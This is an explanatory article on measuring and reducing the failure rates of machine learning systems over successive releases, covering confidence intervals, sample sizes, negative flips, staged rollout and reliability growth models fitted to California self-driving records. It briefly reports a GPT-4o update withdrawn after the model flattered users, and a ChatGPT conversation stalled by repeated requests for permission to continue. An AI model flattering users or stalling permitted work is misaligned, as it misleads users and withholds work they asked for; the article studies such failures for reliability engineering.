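# Measuring and reducing the failure rates of machine learning systems over successive releases

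## What a failure rate is and how it is estimated

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from data or from trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer writes out. Driverless cars, chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) all work this way, and all sometimes fail. Like manufacturers, their developers mostly respond by counting the failures, changing the training data, the training or the surrounding product, then releasing a new version and counting again. If the failure rate falls as a result, reliability engineers call this reliability growth.

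In conventional software, a programmer can often trace a failure to a faulty line and correct it. A learned system's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters, no single one of which is at fault, so after changing the training data, a developer may have only failure counts to show whether the change helped. Counts of rare events can easily be misleading. Supporting a claim such as "this release fails half as often" can take a few thousand observations or nearly a million, depending on how rare the failure was originally.

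### Failures, faults and units of use

A failure is an occasion on which a system does not meet its stated requirement. This definition follows the standard vocabulary of computer engineering, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They distinguish a failure, which occurs where users receive the service, from the fault (or defect) that causes it. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, so a system with no recorded failures may still contain many faults. They cautiously define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and that caution suits learned systems. When a chatbot invents a court case, the failure is plain, but the cause may be some diffuse property of the training data that nobody ever identifies.

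A system can also fail while meeting its specification exactly, if the specification poorly described its purpose. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are an extreme case because they have no specification. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a model's reliability as relative to a stated definition of failure and method of scoring it. A failure category is a class of similar failures that developers name, define and count together. One example would be "cites a publication that does not exist", since two people reading the same transcript would mostly agree on whether it applies.

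A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests measuring an AI system's use in units that track the work done more closely than calendar time does, such as miles for a driverless car or calls for an algorithm. The choice of unit can change the failure rate a great deal. A chatbot that makes one false claim in every ten conversations, with twenty claims per conversation, fails in 10% of conversations but in 0.5% of claims.

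### The same system under different use

Every failure rate also depends on a usage distribution, the mix of situations and requests that a system meets in real use, which reliability engineers call an "operational profile". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four commercial language models, all since superseded, on two sets of programming problems and two sets of reading questions. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed about 53% of the time on programming, averaging the two sets, and 13% of the time on reading. If nine in ten requests are for programming, its overall failure rate is 49%. If nine in ten are for reading, the same model's rate is 17%.

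The mix can even decide which of two models is better. In the same tests GPT-4o failed on 9% of yes/no reading questions and its smaller sibling GPT-4o-mini on 11%, but on high-school reading passages with multiple-choice answers GPT-4o failed 45% of the time and the small model 18%. On those numbers the larger model fails less often only for users whose reading requests are more than about 93% yes/no questions. (The 45% is odd enough to make one wonder about the scoring, which is a reason to state how the scoring works.)

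*Safe and Reliable Machine Learning* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019) describes a model that learned to diagnose pneumonia from one hospital's chest X-rays. The model did well on that hospital's data but significantly worse at two other hospital networks.

Reliability differs from accuracy, which is a score on a fixed set of questions. Software engineers define reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a stated period in a stated environment. If a system fails on a proportion p of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the probability that it completes n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the probability of completing a hundred tasks without failing is 61%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's score on a benchmark's questions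 from the score it would get across the wider population of similar questions. The second score is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark without the evidence showing a difference across the population.

Reliability is also distinct from capability, which is roughly what a system can do when things go well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a modest one very reliable within its limits. An agent that always fails on the same tasks can have the same average success score as one that fails at random, but a user can plan around the predictable agent.

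Safety concerns how bad the failures are, whereas a failure rate counts a formatting slip and a deleted database equally. A system can have a low failure rate and mostly trivial failures but still be unsafe if a few are catastrophic. A machine that keeps shutting itself down harmlessly is unreliable but safe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the disastrous failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. A developer who cares about severity has to count severe failures separately, and those counts are the smallest and the hardest to estimate.

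### From a count to an interval

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 conversations and finds failures in five. The natural estimate of the failure rate is k/n, the number of failures divided by the number of trials, or 0.5%. Another 1,000 conversations with the same system might have produced three failures or nine. A 95% confidence interval puts a range around the estimate to allow for this variation. If the whole test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

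The textbook formula, the Wald interval, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed rate. For five failures in 1,000 the square root comes to 0.00223, and the interval runs from 0.06% to 0.94%. Unfortunately the formula rests on a normal (bell-curve) approximation that is poor for rates close to 0 or 1, which is where anyone studying rare failures works. In the simulations of Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, the Wald interval was among the least accurate methods, and its real coverage sometimes fell far below 95%. The direction of the error matters too. At very low rates, *Better Estimates of Confidence Intervals for Very Low Error Rate Population* warns, both ends of the interval come out too low, and the reader gets too rosy a picture.

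Two better methods are common. The Wilson interval behaves roughly as if the tester had seen four extra trials, two of them failures, which pulls the estimate away from zero when data are scarce. For the example it gives 0.21% to 1.17%. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution, which gives exact probabilities for counts of this kind, and includes every rate that a test based on the observed count would not reject. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that its coverage is at least 95% by construction, though this often makes the interval wider. Here it gives 0.16% to 1.16%. Five failures in a thousand are therefore compatible with true rates from about one in 600 to one in 86.

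### When no failures appear

The Wald formula doesn't work when there are zero failures, because p and the square root are both 0. The interval shrinks to a single point at 0, as if the test had proved that the system never fails. A short derivation gives a usable answer.

If the true failure rate is p, one trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean run very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

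(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n conversations finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a thousand conversations without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

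A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would still occur dozens of times a day in a service with hundreds of millions of daily conversations. To rule out a rate that high, a developer needs n = 3 ÷ (1/10,000,000), or about 30 million conversations with no failures. A pre-release test of 10,000 conversations with no failures can only rule out rates above 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times higher than 1 in 10 million.

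Thirty million conversations are enough only if none of them contains a failure. If the true rate were one in 20 million, well below the target, there would still be a 78% chance of at least one failure in 30 million conversations. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million. A person or program also has to check every conversation, or failures will go unnoticed.

The same arithmetic applies in older industries. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by counting failures alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. Aviation and nuclear engineers also model how each component of a system can fail, which is hard to do for a neural network whose faults nobody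 can locate.

### How many trials it takes to show an improvement

If the release with five failures in 1,000 conversations followed one with ten in 1,000, the halved rate would be only weak evidence that the newer release is better. Fifteen failures would split at least that unevenly between two equally good releases about 30% of the time.

A developer who wants firmer evidence can work out the number of trials in advance. The usual convention accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and aims for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For an old rate p₁ and a new rate p₂, the number of trials needed on each release is approximately

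n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) ÷ 0.005², or about 4,700 trials per release. For a fall from 0.01% to 0.005%, it is 7.85 × (0.00009999 + 0.00005) ÷ 0.00005², or about 471,000 trials per release and nearly a million for the two releases together.

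| Old rate | New rate | Trials on each release | Expected failures, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 471,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 148,000 | 1,477 and 1,329 |

As the last column shows, detecting a halving takes about 47 failures on the old release, whatever the failure rate, so the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to that rate. Each time a developer halves the rate, showing the next halving takes twice as many trials. Detecting a one-tenth reduction in a 1% rate takes about thirty times as much data as detecting a halving, so a team that ships many modest improvements may be unable to confirm any one of them.

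Running the same inputs through both releases and comparing the results pair by pair helps somewhat. If the same inputs tend to make both versions fail, pairing removes the variation that comes from some inputs being harder than others. Miller recommends this method in work for the AI company Anthropic, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues summarise.

### The conditions behind the arithmetic

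These formulas treat a test as a series of tosses of one biased coin. How well real failures fit this model depends on four properties.

Failures should be discrete, with a boundary clear enough for observers to agree on whether one happened. Two parents who each count how often the children misbehaved on a long drive will get different totals. Where the boundary is vague, the failure count k depends on who is counting, and a stricter or more lenient grader at the next release can change the rate even if the system stays the same.

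It helps greatly if they are repeatable, so that the same input under the same conditions brings the failure back. Most drivers know the rattle that stops as soon as the car reaches the garage. Strictly, a tester can estimate the rate of a random failure perfectly well; the trouble comes in confirming a fix. If a prompt sets off a failure one time in five, a single clean rerun after the repair would happen 80% of the time with no repair at all, and it takes 14 clean reruns in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The same average score can go with either sort of failure. NIST found that a set of language models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical statements were valid, yet their results on any one table question were the more consistent. (Metrics built on repeated runs matter most for AI agents.)

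Independence means that one failure does not make another more likely. A power cut that stops nine clocks is one event. In AI testing, independence usually fails because several conversations come from the same user or several prompts are variants of one another. Anglin shows that intervals for such clustered data are accurate only after a correction to the effective sample size. A standard formula divides n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each cluster and r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand conversations from a hundred users, ten each, are equivalent to about 357 independent ones. If none of the conversations contains a failure, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.84% instead of 0.3%. Memory causes a similar problem within a single system. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that each start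 in a fresh session, and exclude agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

Finally, the trials have to come from a usage distribution that stays the same. Users of AI systems change what they ask for as the systems improve, which can make a better release look worse. For example, an old release might fail on 50% of programming requests and 10% of reading requests. If one request in five is for programming, its overall failure rate is 18%. The new release cuts those rates to 40% and 8%, but users notice and programming grows to half of all requests, so the overall rate rises to 24%. Applying both releases' rates to the old mix of requests shows the improvement, from 18% to 14.4%, but the developer can do this only if they recorded the type of each request.

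## How failures in a learned system are recorded, fixed and checked

To lower a failure rate, a developer repeats the same steps at every release: collect failures, group similar ones, rank the groups by frequency and severity, change the system, check that the change broke nothing else, release it to a small share of users, and measure again. OpenAI's five-step process for ChatGPT's conversations with people in distress is one version. Factories and software firms worked in much the same way long before chatbots, but they could rely on things that a developer of learned systems cannot.

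### Six Sigma and CMMI

Six Sigma is a quality method that Motorola developed in the 1980s. Its practitioners define a problem, measure how often it occurs, analyse the causes, improve the process, and then control it so that the gain lasts. They count defects per million opportunities (DPMO), where an opportunity is any place at which a unit of product could go wrong:

DPMO = defects ÷ (units × opportunities per unit) × 1,000,000

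A factory that finds 30 bad solder joints on 1,000 circuit boards, with 200 joints on each, has a defect rate of 150 per million joints. The Six Sigma target is 3.4 per million.

All this assumes that a defect is a departure from a written tolerance, that people can count the opportunities for defects, and that the process stays the same long enough to measure. Soldering meets these assumptions very well. For a chatbot, an opportunity could be a conversation, a reply or a single factual claim. The chatbot in the earlier example, which fails in 10% of conversations but 0.5% of claims, has 100,000 defects per million opportunities if the developer counts conversations and 5,000 if the developer counts claims. If the developer checks each claim against ten separate rules and counts each check as an opportunity, the figure drops to 500 without any improvement in the chatbot.

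Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University, rates organisations instead of products. At level 1, results depend on who does the work. At level 2, teams plan and track each project, and at level 3 the whole organisation follows standard processes. At level 4, managers control those processes statistically, and at level 5 they use the measurements to keep improving the processes. The assumption is that a well-run, repeatable process produces predictable products.

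A company can document every setting used to train a model, but repeating the training doesn't reproduce the same failures. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same data. The two copies had almost identical error rates, 30.24% and 30.29%, but the second misclassified some images that the first had got right, and these made up 6.44% of the test set.

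### Finding failures that nobody listed

User reports and testing both miss failures, because users report what annoys them and testers look for what they already suspect. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 publicly documented incidents and judged 53% "silent", meaning that they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. One independent researcher collected these incidents, and the collection leaves out failures that nobody found.

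*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried using AI models to search past conversations for problems that aren't on any list. A reasoning model looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and checks whether ChatGPT did anything that might explain it. The model quotes its evidence and scores each problem's severity from 0 to 7. AI models then group the problems into themes. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

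Conversations in which sentiment worsened were "roughly twice as likely" to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Sheahan gives no base rates. If 1% of ordinary conversations contained a violation, only about 2% of those in which sentiment worsened would contain one. If sentiment worsened in one conversation in twenty, those conversations would contain only about a tenth of all violations. Searching them can therefore reveal new categories of failure, but measuring how common each category is still requires a random sample.

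Some of these failures would be hard to find any other way. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended almost every message, including eight in a row, with the same request for permission to continue instead of continuing. Each message was acceptable on its own, so a grader checking them one at a time would probably have passed them all. In another conversation, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was, and ChatGPT repeatedly insisted that it was a different, weaker earthquake listed in an out-of-date source.

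On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 was a better judge than OpenAI's older o3 model, which was better than o1. The evidence all comes from OpenAI, though the judges did detect differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users had already complained about. A more basic limit is that a search that starts from worsening user sentiment will tend to miss failures that please the user, such as flattery.

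### What a failure record contains

A bug report for ordinary software lists the steps that produce the fault, the expected result, the actual result, the software version and the machine it ran on. It usually also includes a severity rating and any error messages. A programmer who follows the steps on the same version will normally see the same fault.

One of Sheahan's cases shows why a learned system needs more. A user asked for an Excel macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, to delete certain data. The wording could have meant particular cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and suggested no backup, and the user reported losing everything. An engineer investigating this would want a record of:

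- the exact input, in the user's own wording, because a paraphrase might remove the ambiguity;
- the context, meaning everything else the model read, such as earlier messages, saved memories, retrieved documents and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions);
- the version of the model, and of any filter or other software around it;
- the sampling settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word;
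- the number of repeats, and how many of them failed;
- the grader, with its version and instructions.

A failure record should state how many times the request was repeated and how many of those tries failed, rather than that the failure "happens sometimes". If the same request produces row-deleting code in 4 of 20 tries, the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate runs from about 8% to 42%. After a fix, an engineer would need several dozen tries without a failure to be confident that the rate had fallen below 8%.

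The record of a failure should include the grader's version, because a new grader can change the measured failure rate. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had language models grade search results for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3 and compared the grades with human ones. Under one fixed set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with the newer GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the humans from 55.8% to 35.6%. With instructions that scored each result against a list of questions, the same replacement raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. A developer who upgrades the product and the grader in the same month may therefore see the failure rate change only because the grading did. Running the new grader on a sample of old outputs shows how much of the change comes from the grader.

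### Grouping and ranking

Developers can group failures by symptom or by cause. Symptoms are easier to count, because two people can usually agree on what the output got wrong, but causes matter more for assigning the work. As Bajaj points out, the same wrong answer might come from an out-of-date document index, a supplier's unannounced change to the model, or a missing check on the output. Each needs a different repair, often by a different team. The cause of a failure in a learned system is often only a guess, so it makes sense to count by symptom and record the suspected cause in a separate field that engineers can revise.

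Ranking usually starts from frequency multiplied by severity. This can understate rare, severe failures, because it treats a severity of 7 as seven times as bad as a severity of 1, when the scale only puts failures in order. Suppose that unnecessary follow-up questions spoil 1% of conversations at severity 1, and that code which destroys data appears in 0.02% at severity 7. The products are 0.01 and 0.0014, so the follow-up questions rank as about seven times as urgent, which few people would agree with. One remedy is to give severe failures their own list and limit. Bajaj proposes something similar, with separate "failure budgets", or acceptable failure rates, for critical decisions, customer-facing products, internal tools and experiments.

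### The available fixes and what they break

| Fix | What the developer does | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds examples of the right behaviour and retrains | Unrelated behaviour, because the same parameters serve every task |
| Reward | Changes what earns a high score during training | Quality that the score doesn't capture |
| System prompt | Adds a standing instruction | Conversations for which nobody intended the instruction |
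| Filter | Runs a second program that blocks suspect inputs or outputs | Legitimate requests that resemble bad ones |
| Routing | Sends risky requests to another model | Requests that the usual model would have handled correctly |
| Product limits | Removes a feature or restricts where people can use it | Useful work outside the limits |

A developer can change a system prompt, a filter, the routing or a product limit within hours and undo it just as quickly. Changing the training data or reward requires another round of training, which may shift any of the model's behaviour. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after the model began flattering its users.

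A filter can stop failures without changing the model, but when failures are rare, it mostly blocks good outputs. Suppose a failure occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and a filter catches 90% of failures and wrongly blocks 1% of all other conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, the filter would block 90 of the 100 with failures and 999 of those without.

Teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer has a similar drawback, since the model may start declining questions it used to get right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a way to limit this loss. The answering model stays unchanged, and the system either gives that model's answer or abstains. The researchers set the threshold for abstaining by measuring, on held-out images, how many originally correct answers it would replace with abstentions.

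Product limits lower the failure rate partly by changing the usage distribution. A taxi company that keeps its driverless cars off motorways may well have fewer crashes, but its software drives no better, and the old rate may return when the company lifts the limit.

### Negative flips

Retraining a model usually corrects its errors on some inputs and introduces errors on others. Yan and colleagues at Amazon called the inputs that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong "negative flips". The negative flip rate is their share of all test inputs. In one experiment, replacing a small image classifier with a larger one reduced the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%, but 4.89% of the images were negative flips. For every 10,000 images, the larger model corrected 928 errors and introduced 489 new ones.

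| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 6,487 | 489 | 6,976 |
| Old model wrong | 928 | 2,096 | 3,024 |
| Total | 7,415 | 2,585 | 10,000 |

The new model gets 439 more images right, which is a clear improvement. It does so by gaining 928 and losing 489. Somebody whose photo collection is full of the 489 has a worse product, and so does a company whose other software depended on those answers. (Some researchers divide by the inputs that the old model got right, which turns the same result from 4.89% into 7.0%. Published flip rates need checking for this before anyone compares them.)

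To reduce negative flips, Yan and colleagues added a penalty to the training of the new model for departing from the old model's outputs:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ w(x) × distance between new and old outputs on x

The weight w(x) is 6 for images that the old model classified correctly and 1 for the rest, so training pushes the new model to imitate the old one most strongly where the old one was right. This penalty cut negative flips (images the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) from 4.89% to 2.90%, but raised the error rate from 25.85% to 26.32%. Averaging the outputs of sixteen separately trained networks produced fewer negative flips and fewer errors than the penalty did, but it requires running all sixteen for every image.

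Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 after fine-tuning both in the same way for a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the questions were negative flips, which the old model answered correctly and the new one got wrong. About as many must have flipped the other way. The researchers then trained a small add-on for the new model that pulled its predictions towards the old model's wherever the new model predicted the wrong next word. Negative flips fell by about 40% and accuracy rose to 79.53%. But the same method slightly increased negative flips in one upgrade of Microsoft's Phi models.

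Counting the outputs that get worse after an update is harder for free text, which is what people mostly want from chatbots. Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written one and counted any drop in score as a regression. By this measure, 49% of summaries got worse between Llama 1 and Llama 2, both now old models. Two equally good summarisers that word things differently would produce about the same figure, so it is weak evidence that quality fell.

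A developer could keep the old model running and send it only the requests that the new one is likely to break, if those requests could be predicted. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs across six upgrades of small open models and found that no signal worked best everywhere. In one of their examples, the old model correctly calculated a teacher's weekly income as $7,425, while the new one answered $2,925, the figure you get by counting the classes for one weekday instead of five. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best predictor of such errors on multiple-choice questions. On programming and harder mathematics, comparing the two models' word probabilities helped more often.

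Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss gave a clear net gain. The gain was 1.8 percentage points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems, and the researchers chose the risk signal after seeing the results. In the other two cases, the old model's own mistakes cancelled most or all of the benefit.

### Regression tests and staged release

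Developers try to catch flips, inputs that the old release handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, before users do. To find them, they keep a regression suite, a stored set of inputs that they run on every candidate release. The suite should include past failures, to check that they stay fixed, and many ordinary cases that already worked. Passing the suite proves very little if the developer also trains on those inputs, so developers have to keep some of them out of training. They can also replay past conversations through a new model before release.

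One run of each test is often enough for conventional software, but it can misjudge which answers have changed between versions of a language model. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran each of 2,000 exam questions ten times on both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and applied a formula that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really changed. The formula divides the change in a score by the measurement error expected in that change. A single run of each question showed changes on 329 questions, 83 of which the formula classed as noise. The single run also missed 179 of the 425 changes that the formula counted as real.

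The formula, however, classes too many changes as reliable. It applies one average error to every question, so going from five correct answers in ten to seven in ten counts as a reliable change. Two sets of ten coin tosses differ by two or more heads about half the time. (The paper also gives conflicting totals for changed questions, about 425 in one place and 591 in another.) Cacioli is surely right that one run is too few, but ten runs can only show large changes on any single question. The developer can detect smaller changes by pooling many questions in a category.

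After testing, the developer releases the new version in stages, starting with perhaps 1% of users, chosen at random, while everyone else keeps the old one. If nothing looks wrong, the developer raises the share in steps to 100%. Because both versions run at the same time, a change in what people ask for affects both equally and the comparison stays fair. The developer also needs to keep the old version ready, so that switching back takes minutes.

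The regressions that a partial release can detect depend on traffic. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a 1% release gives the new version 100,000 a day. Suppose a regression doubles a failure rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting it takes about 235,000 conversations on each version, or about two and a half days. If the rate doubles from one in a million to two in a million, the same test takes 23.5 million conversations on each version, or nearly eight months. Few companies would wait that long, so very rare regressions will usually reach everybody. Both estimates assume that a grader reads every conversation and makes no mistakes.

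### Tesla's data loop and the "march of nines"

Tesla's work on self-driving is a clear example of the whole cycle. Andrej Karpathy, who led that work from 2017 to 2022, described the process at an event for investors in 2019. When engineers noticed a mistake, such as software that identified a bicycle on a car's rear rack as a separate bicycle in the road, they had customers' cars send back similar images. People labelled the images correctly, and the engineers retrained the network on them, sent the updated software to the cars and began looking for mistakes again. A large fleet makes it easier to collect examples of rare events. An event that one driver meets once in a million miles will turn up about once a day in a fleet that drives a million miles a day.

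In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why self-driving had taken so long. Karpathy called it "a march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each extra nine means a tenfold cut in failures. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has "just the first nine", and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". About a decade earlier he had taken what he remembered as a perfect ride in an early Waymo car, and had thought then that the technology was very close.

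This is an experienced practitioner's rule of thumb, and he offered no measurements for it. When asked about progress during his five years at Tesla, he said "maybe three nines or two nines. I don't know what it is". Those two answers differ by a factor of ten in the failure rate.

Whether each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work depends on how the failures are spread across categories. Suppose every category takes a week to fix. If each is a tenth as common as the one before, fixing the most common one removes 90% of the remaining failures, so every nine takes a week. If instead the second category is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, the failures that remain after K fixes are roughly proportional to 1/K. Going from ten fixes to a hundred then adds one nine, and adding another requires a thousand fixes in total. Driving failures may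 well be closer to this second pattern, because roads keep producing odd situations, unless one change to the training fixes many categories at once.

Patel suggested that newer products might improve faster, because language models already come with much of the general understanding that self-driving teams had to build. Karpathy was not fully persuaded, and said these models still have many gaps to fill. Even if each additional nine took the same amount of engineering, it would take ten times as much testing. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a system has reached three nines, and about 30,000 to show that it has reached four.

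## Reliability growth models and California's records of self-driving tests

Karpathy's "march of nines" is a claim about how fast failure rates fall, and engineers have been fitting curves to falling failure rates since the 1960s. A reliability growth model is a formula, fitted to past failures, that predicts the failure rate after more testing and repair. If failure rates keep following the curve, a developer can estimate how much more testing a product needs before it is reliable enough to sell. California's public records of self-driving tests gave statisticians a rare chance to apply these models to a learned system, since most companies keep such data private.

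### A fixed stock of faults

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest growth models for software in 1972. In their model a program starts with an unknown number of faults, N₀, and each fault causes failures at the same rate, φ. After each failure, programmers remove the fault behind it. While they wait for the i-th failure, the failure rate is

φ × (N₀ − i + 1)

Suppose a driving program has 20 faults, each causing 0.1 failures per thousand miles. It starts at 2 failures per thousand miles, falls to 1 after ten repairs and reaches zero after twenty. The average wait for the next failure is one divided by the current rate, so the first ten faults take about 6,700 miles to find on average, and the twentieth alone takes 10,000. In practice, engineers have to estimate the initial number of faults, N₀, and the failure rate each one adds, φ, from how the gaps between failures lengthen.

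The model assumes that the number of faults is finite, that every fault causes failures equally often, that each repair removes its fault without adding another, and that people use the program in the same way throughout. Equal rates are unrealistic even for ordinary software, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Tian's lecture slides, *Software Reliability and Safety* (2023), describe a later variant by Moranda in which each repair cuts the failure rate by the same proportion, so early repairs reduce it the most.

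### The power law

A different model came from aircraft parts. In 1964 Duane plotted the cumulative number of failures in several development programmes against cumulative test time, with both on logarithmic scales, and found that the points lay close to a straight line. Crow turned this observation into a statistical model in 1974, and the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised it, so engineers call it the Crow-AMSAA model. The expected number of failures by time t is

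N(t) = λt^β

and the failure intensity, which is the failure rate at that moment, is

λβt^(β−1)

Here t is the total testing so far, λ sets the scale, and β sets the speed of improvement. The failure rate falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1.

With λ = 10, β = 0.6 and t in thousands of miles, the intensity is 6t^(−0.4). It falls from 6 failures per thousand miles at t = 1 to about 0.95 at t = 100, when the expected total is about 158 failures. Cutting the intensity tenfold requires cumulative testing to grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.4), or about 316. A team that starts measuring after its first thousand miles would gain one nine by 316,000 miles and a second by 100 million.

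These figures are very sensitive to β. Cutting the failure rate tenfold takes 100 times the testing at β = 0.5 and 100,000 times at β = 0.8. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gives an extreme example where a severity-weighted failure rate has to fall by a factor of two million. With an exponent equivalent to β = 0.5, this takes 4 trillion miles, somewhat more than all American motorists drive in a year. With the equivalent of β = 0.7, it takes about 10²¹ miles, 250 million times as far. A few dozen failures are too few to estimate β precisely enough to choose between those forecasts.

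### Four companies' test records

Since 2014 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has allowed companies to test self-driving cars on public roads with a person in the driver's seat. A disengagement occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology has failed or the driver needs to take over to stay safe. Under the rules in force in 2020, companies reported their disengagements once a year, along with the miles each car drove each month.

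In *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, Merkel (2018) fitted growth models to the records for 2015 to 2017. He argued that proving the safety of one unchanging version of a car would take an infeasible amount of driving, whereas a growth model can use data from a car that keeps changing. Companies reported only monthly totals until December 2017, when they had to start giving the date of each disengagement, which allowed a finer analysis.

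*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) covers the two years from December 2017 for four companies that tested extensively: Waymo (which began as Google's self-driving project), Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. It models each car's expected disengagements on a given day as the company's underlying rate that day multiplied by the miles the car drove, and compares three standard curves for the underlying rate. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the rate falls more and more slowly and the total number of failures grows without limit. In the Weibull and Gompertz models, the total levels off, and in the Gompertz model the rate can rise before it falls. As a check, the paper also fits a spline, a flexible curve made of short smooth pieces.

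*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reanalysed the same records, which Zheng, Clark and colleagues had placed in a public repository (*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, 2025). It added up each company's disengagements by month and estimated a single steady trend. In the table, the fitted rates come from the earlier study. The monthly changes come from the reanalysis, with 95% intervals calculated from its standard errors.

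| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Fitted rate per 1,000 miles, start and end | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | about 0.1 to 0.05 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | about 0.2 to 0.05 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | about 10 to 0.1 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | about 0.6 throughout | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

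The earlier study concluded that reliability was improving overall. Cruise's improvement is the most convincing, because both analyses found it and the data come from a large fleet. Pony AI's hundredfold fall is much weaker evidence than it looks, because all of its disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars driving about ten miles a day. The starting rate of 10 is therefore a poor measure of the fleet's reliability.

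The trend found for Waymo depends on the method. If disengagements were independent, the monthly counts would vary about as much as a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events) predicts, but Waymo's varied about twice as much. Once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could not distinguish the trend from zero, because their estimate was compatible with anything from a 72% fall to a 28% rise over two years. Their method also assumes a single steady trend, which Waymo's disengagement rate may not have followed. The published parameters of the Gompertz curve imply that the rate rose from 0.076 to 0.094 per thousand miles over the first eight months and then fell to 0.056.

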